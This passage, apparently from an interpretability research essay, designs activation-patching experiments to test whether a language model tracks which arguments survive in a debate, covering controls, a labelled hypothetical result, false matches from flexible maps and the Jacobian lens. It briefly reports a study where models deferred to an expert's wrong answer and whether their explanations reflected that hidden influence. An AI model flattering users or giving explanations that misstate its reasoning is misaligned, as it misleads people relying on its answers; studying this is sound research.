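Attack graphs translate easily into programs. *Beyond But-for Test* (2026) writes such a graph as a set of equations, one for each argument, and an intervention fixes the label of one argument while leaving the other equations alone. For the bridge exchange, the program is:

B stands = not (the reply defeats B)

A stands = not (B stands)

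answer = YES if A stands, otherwise NO.

In the receiving run, the driver answers the passenger's objection with an irrelevant remark about the app's new logo (C′). B stands, so A doesn't, and the answer is NO. In the donor run, the driver says that the fault was in another city (C), so B doesn't stand. The experimenter copies the state for "B stands" from the donor run into the receiving run. The program predicts that the answer changes to YES, although the only reply in the text is still about the logo.

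The last-speaker habit predicts no change, because the driver speaks last in both runs. A model with this habit accepts A in the logo run without any intervention, so its behaviour alone would reveal the habit. The experiment should therefore use only pairs of exchanges that the model already judges correctly, and distinguish between ways of reaching those judgments. For instance, a model might go directly from the wording of the reply to a verdict on A, without any separate state for B.

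The copied state could flip the answer from NO to YES without being about B. It could instead be the finished verdict on A, or the general "yes" signal that complicated the steering experiments. Asking several questions about the same exchange separates these possibilities. In the last column of the table, the passenger also objects that the app is showing last year's roadworks, and the driver never answers that objection.

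| What the copied state records | Does A still stand? | Has A failed? | Does B still stand? | Does A still stand, with a second objection unanswered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether B stands | NO to YES | YES to NO | YES to NO | stays NO |
| The verdict on A | NO to YES | YES to NO | stays YES | NO to YES |
| A general "yes" | NO to YES | stays YES | stays YES | NO to YES |
| Who spoke last | no change | no change | no change | no change |

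The second objection matters most, because a state that records only the defeat of B should not restore an argument that faces another good objection. Copying the state from one irrelevant reply, such as a remark that the app comes in eleven languages, to another should also change nothing.

The experimenter should record the answer margin as well as the answer, since on a gradual account A recovers only partly and might not cross the line between NO and YES. If m is the margin for YES, then

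recovery = (m_copied − m_logo) / (m_other city − m_logo)

is 0 if copying has no effect and 1 if it has the same effect as changing the reply itself.

Pairs of good and bad replies need reliable labels. In one of Deveci and colleagues' program-checked tasks, the model must make an attacked claim justified again by adding to the premises and rules. A successful and an unsuccessful addition for the same claim, written in ordinary language, could serve as C and C′.

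### Where to copy, and what to compare it with

A good place to copy activations is the last token of the exchange, before the question. The model hasn't yet read which of the four questions it must answer, so it can't have computed a YES or NO. It may not have computed whether B stands either, so the prompt should begin with an instruction to track which arguments survive.

Copying activations at a single token leaves the words about the logo intact at the other positions, so later layers can work out the verdict again from the text. Copying the activations for every word of the reply would change too much, because it would amount to replacing the reply. The two replies should also have the same number of tokens so that their positions line up.

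Activations mostly reflect the words in early layers and the coming answer in the last layers. The experimenter can try several middle layers on practice topics, choose one, and run the test once on topics not used to choose it. The size of the subspace also matters, because a large one can encode the whole reply. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version of the search that learns the size during training.

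Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, chooses the layer by how well the variable can be read there, never by whether the intervention works. This prevents searching for a layer that happens to give the desired result. But the rule selected layers 2 and 3 for two of the models, and those layers may be too early for a model to have evaluated an argument.

That study is most useful for its controls. Models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that an expert favoured a particular wrong option, which raised the share of answers naming that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. The models then explained their answers, and Eftekharizadeh tested whether the explanations drew on the state that the expert's opinion had produced. Copying activations from the answering stage into the explanation stage shifted the model's predictions by 0.194 on the study's scale,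 but copying them from a run in which the expert had named a different option shifted them by 0.189. Almost all of the effect therefore came from inserting activations from another run, whatever they contained.

In another model, a direction fitted to the expert's choice had a larger effect than a random direction. But a direction that Eftekharizadeh fitted in the same way to shuffled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of that effect, so the random control alone would have made the result look more convincing than it was.

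The bridge experiment needs at least three controls: a random subspace, a subspace trained on shuffled labels, and a donor run with another irrelevant reply. A random subspace will contain little of the difference between the two runs, so copying it changes the activation only slightly. The experimenter should scale that change up to the length of the change made by copying the subspace under test. Otherwise the random subspace could have little effect on the output simply because the change was too small.

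### An invented result

Suppose that the test has 200 pairs of exchanges on 20 new topics, and that the model rejects A after the irrelevant reply and accepts it after the good one in all of them. Copying the state for "B stands" flips the answer from NO to YES in 120 pairs, a rate of 60%. The standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 0.035,

so the 95% interval is 0.6 ± 1.96 × 0.035, or about 53% to 67%. Copying a random subspace with a change of the same length flips 20 pairs, or 10%. Since both tests use the same pairs, at least 100 pairs flip only when the experimenter copies the trained subspace.

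The interval is too narrow if pairs on the same topic tend to flip together. With ten pairs per topic and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the 200 pairs give only as much information as 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 71, independent pairs. The interval then widens to 49–71%, still far above the control.

This would rule out the last-speaker habit and show that something at that token affects the verdict on A, but it would not yet show that the state concerns B. If the verdict on A also flipped in 55% of the exchanges with a second, unanswered objection, the subspace would probably contain that verdict, or a signal that the driver is winning. If the verdict flipped in few of those exchanges, and the model also changed its answer on whether B stands from YES to NO, the results would favor the argument-graph account over the simpler explanations.

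The shuffled-label control could change the conclusion even if the random control doesn't. If it flipped 90 pairs, three quarters of the effect would not depend on whether the objection stands.

The 80 pairs that don't flip are harder to interpret. Copying the entire activation at the same token can help explain them. If this flips 130 pairs, the subspace carries most of what that token can contribute, and the remaining pairs probably depend on information at other positions. If it flips 190, the subspace misses much of the relevant information at that token.

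If no subspace at any layer flipped more pairs than the controls, the model might still have a state for B that is nonlinear, spread over several tokens, or duplicated elsewhere. A positive result would also be limited. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that an intervention can support a claim about its effect under the tested conditions, but doesn't establish that the experimenter has found the mechanism or that the effect will generalise. For example, a result for single objections and replies wouldn't show how the model handles a long debate.

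### Can any network match any program?

The search chooses the subspace that makes the network behave like the program, so it might create the match instead of finding it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map between activations and program variables can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any program that solves the same task. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. A sufficiently flexible map can then identify the input from its activation, compute the program's answer, and set an activation that produces this answer, so the reasoning we wanted to attribute to the network happens in the map.

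The proof assumes that the network can do the task, but in practice flexible maps succeeded even when the network couldn't. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is Juana. With flexible nonlinear maps, they matched a simple program for this task almost perfectly to untrained language models with random weights. A flexible map trained on bridge exchanges could presumably find a state for "B stands" in an untrained network too.

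One reply is to allow only linear maps, such as the rotations in distributed alignment search. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's ability during training and was nearly perfect only at the end. The restriction seems reasonable on current evidence because, according to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly.

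But linear maps can also create a false match. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 after the good reply and −1 after the remark about the logo, but later layers don't use it and compute the verdict from the text instead. The second is 0 in both runs, but raising it would push the answer towards YES. Suppose we then copy the component along the diagonal between the two from the good-reply run into the logo run. The donor activation is (1, 0) and the receiving activation is (−1, 0), so the difference is (2, 0), and its part along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding this to the receiving activation gives (0, 1), which pushes the answer towards YES. The swap changes the answer by linking a number that distinguishes the replies to a number that controls the answer, although the model never connects them.

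In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found such connections in real models. They trained a map to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, as if English had "the man is" but "the woman are". No competent model follows this rule, but the map worked in Pythia-1b. The map was only slightly more flexible than a rotation. Rotations alone worked much less well, though the paper proves that rotations can fail in the same way under stricter conditions.

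The same kind of map found a subspace in Llama-3.1-8B that seemed to record whether to carry a one in two-digit addition. Swapping its contents changed the tens digit as predicted. But deleting the subspace reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model apparently didn't need it to add. The experimenter should also test deletion on the bridge exchange. If the model relies on the subspace for "B stands", deleting it should make the model judge the good reply and the logo remark alike.

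Sutter and colleagues also found that for a real feature, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, ordinary activations already lay in the regions that produced the matching verb form. For false features, the activations differed in a direction that had no effect on the output, at right angles to the direction that did.

Testing the map on material unlike its training data also helps protect against a false match. In the 2025 experiments, flexible maps worked on new sentences but failed when the test sentences used names absent from training. For the bridge exchange, the test should include new topics, wording and patterns of attack. A subspace trained only on exchanges with one objection can't have learned to keep A rejected when a second objection remains.

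A third safeguard is to fit rival programs using the same search, data and subspace size. One rival would represent whether the reply mentions the same thing as the objection, and another would store only the verdict on A. In Geiger and colleagues' experiment with taxis and cars, a rival program that stored only the word in the first sentence reached an IIA of 96%, against 100% for the program with the entailment variable. Without that comparison, 96% would have looked like excellent evidence for the rival.

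Finally, the experimenter should run the whole search on a copy of the model with random weights. Geiger and colleagues could not raise the IIA of small random networks, but they could when the networks had far more neurons than inputs. Language models have thousands of numbers in each activation, so this check is particularly important for them.

### Reading a verdict the model doesn't state

A direction that comes from somewhere other than the argument items avoids much of this problem, because the experimenter hasn't fitted it to the program. Anthropic published a method in 2026 that could supply such directions, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The method, called the Jacobian lens, lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later in the text. For each layer, the researchers computed the matrix

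J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h,

which describes how a small change in the activation h changes the final activations at that token and later ones. They averaged over 1,000 prompts of ordinary text. Multiplying an activation by J and then applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every word. The logit lens leaves out J and works less well in earlier layers.

The lens can show intermediate steps that the model never writes down. After "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swaps produced the predicted answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer,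 which suggests that the model used the concept to work out the answer.

Reinstatement has the same structure: the defeat of B is the unspoken step between reading the reply and accepting A. The lens also shows words that express judgments. While Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results, the lens showed "fake", "false" and "fraud", although the model's reply didn't mention the deception. When the researchers made Sonnet 4.5 begin its answer by choosing an option it had earlier rejected, the lens showed "BUT", even though the model usually went on to defend that option. So "refuted", or a simpler word such as "wrong", could plausibly appear after the driver's good reply.

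The experimenter could first check, on many topics, whether such words appear more often after C than after C′, using texts that contain none of them. The experimenter could then swap the direction for "refuted" with the one for "valid" and ask the four questions in the table. If the model works through the arguments in steps, a word for the failure of B should appear at an earlier layer than a word for the success of A. Similarly, when Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed the result of each step in order: 21, then 42, then 49.

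Even if the lens clearly produced "refuted", it would be ambiguous which argument the word applied to, because the lens produces a list of words without showing how they relate. After the passenger's objection, the word would apply to A, and after the driver's reply it would apply to B. The lens also works with single tokens, so it can miss words that the model splits into pieces and ideas that no single word expresses, such as "the objection has failed".

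A missing word would be weak evidence that the model has no such state. In one of Anthropic's experiments, models read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. It used information about the language that the swap hadn't changed for this routine task. If a model judges objections in the same automatic way, the word could be missing from the lens even when the model evaluates the exchange correctly. Asking explicitly whether the objection stands might make the word appear, since a count of the characters in a line appeared in the lens only when the task required the model to report or use the number. But the experiment would then show how the model answers a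 question about the objection, and the model might judge A through a different process when nobody asks about B.
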